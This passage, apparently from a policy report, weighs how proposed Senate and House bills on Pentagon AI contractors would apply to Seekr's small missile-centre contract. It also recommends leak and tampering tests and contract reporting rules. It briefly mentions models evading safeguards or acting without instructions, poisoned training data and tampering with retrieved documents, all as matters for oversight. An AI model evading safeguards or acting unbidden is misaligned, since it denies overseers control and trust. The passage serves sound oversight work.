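Shanahan's distinction works well for accuracy, since a false alarm in an experiment changes no weapon. It works less well for secrecy, because even an experiment risks theft once someone loads real design data. The centre could therefore let Seekr start quickly on invented or declassified systems, and require tests for leaks and tampering before giving the agents any information about a real weapon. Tests for missed flaws could wait until engineers were ready to rely on the results.

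### What the Senate bill would require

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their models, who has access to the model weights, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without instructions.

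They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

The bill would almost certainly not apply to Seekr's contract, because it covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. If Seekr's contract is worth about $249,000, the threshold is about 400 times that amount. Even a "strategic breakthrough" award of $30 million would be well below the threshold.

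The bill could still affect Seekr indirectly if its agents used a model from a larger contractor such as OpenAI. The bill would require OpenAI to report the theft of its own model, but would not require Seekr to report the theft of the missile centre's fine-tuned model or its list of flaws. A threshold based on money suits companies that supply the whole department, but it is a poor measure of risk for a small contract that involves very sensitive data.

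An earlier bill from Gillibrand, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), has no such threshold and explicitly covers contracts for fine-tuning. It would require reports of poisoned training data and of tampering with the documents that a model searches. But it applies only to companies that provide a frontier model designated by the defence secretary, so it would cover Seekr only if the secretary designated its model. Its testing requirements apply only to operational use and exempt experiments in a controlled environment.

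Representative Ronny Jackson's proposed amendment to the House defence bill has a much wider definition. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) covers any contractor that develops or runs AI systems for the Pentagon and has access to the models or related technical information. That description fits Seekr, but the amendment offers only voluntary guidance, on matters such as vetting staff and monitoring access.

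The missile centre could use its own contract to require Seekr to report theft or tampering within 72 hours, without waiting for Congress. It could extend that requirement beyond the model to the exploits and agent logs.
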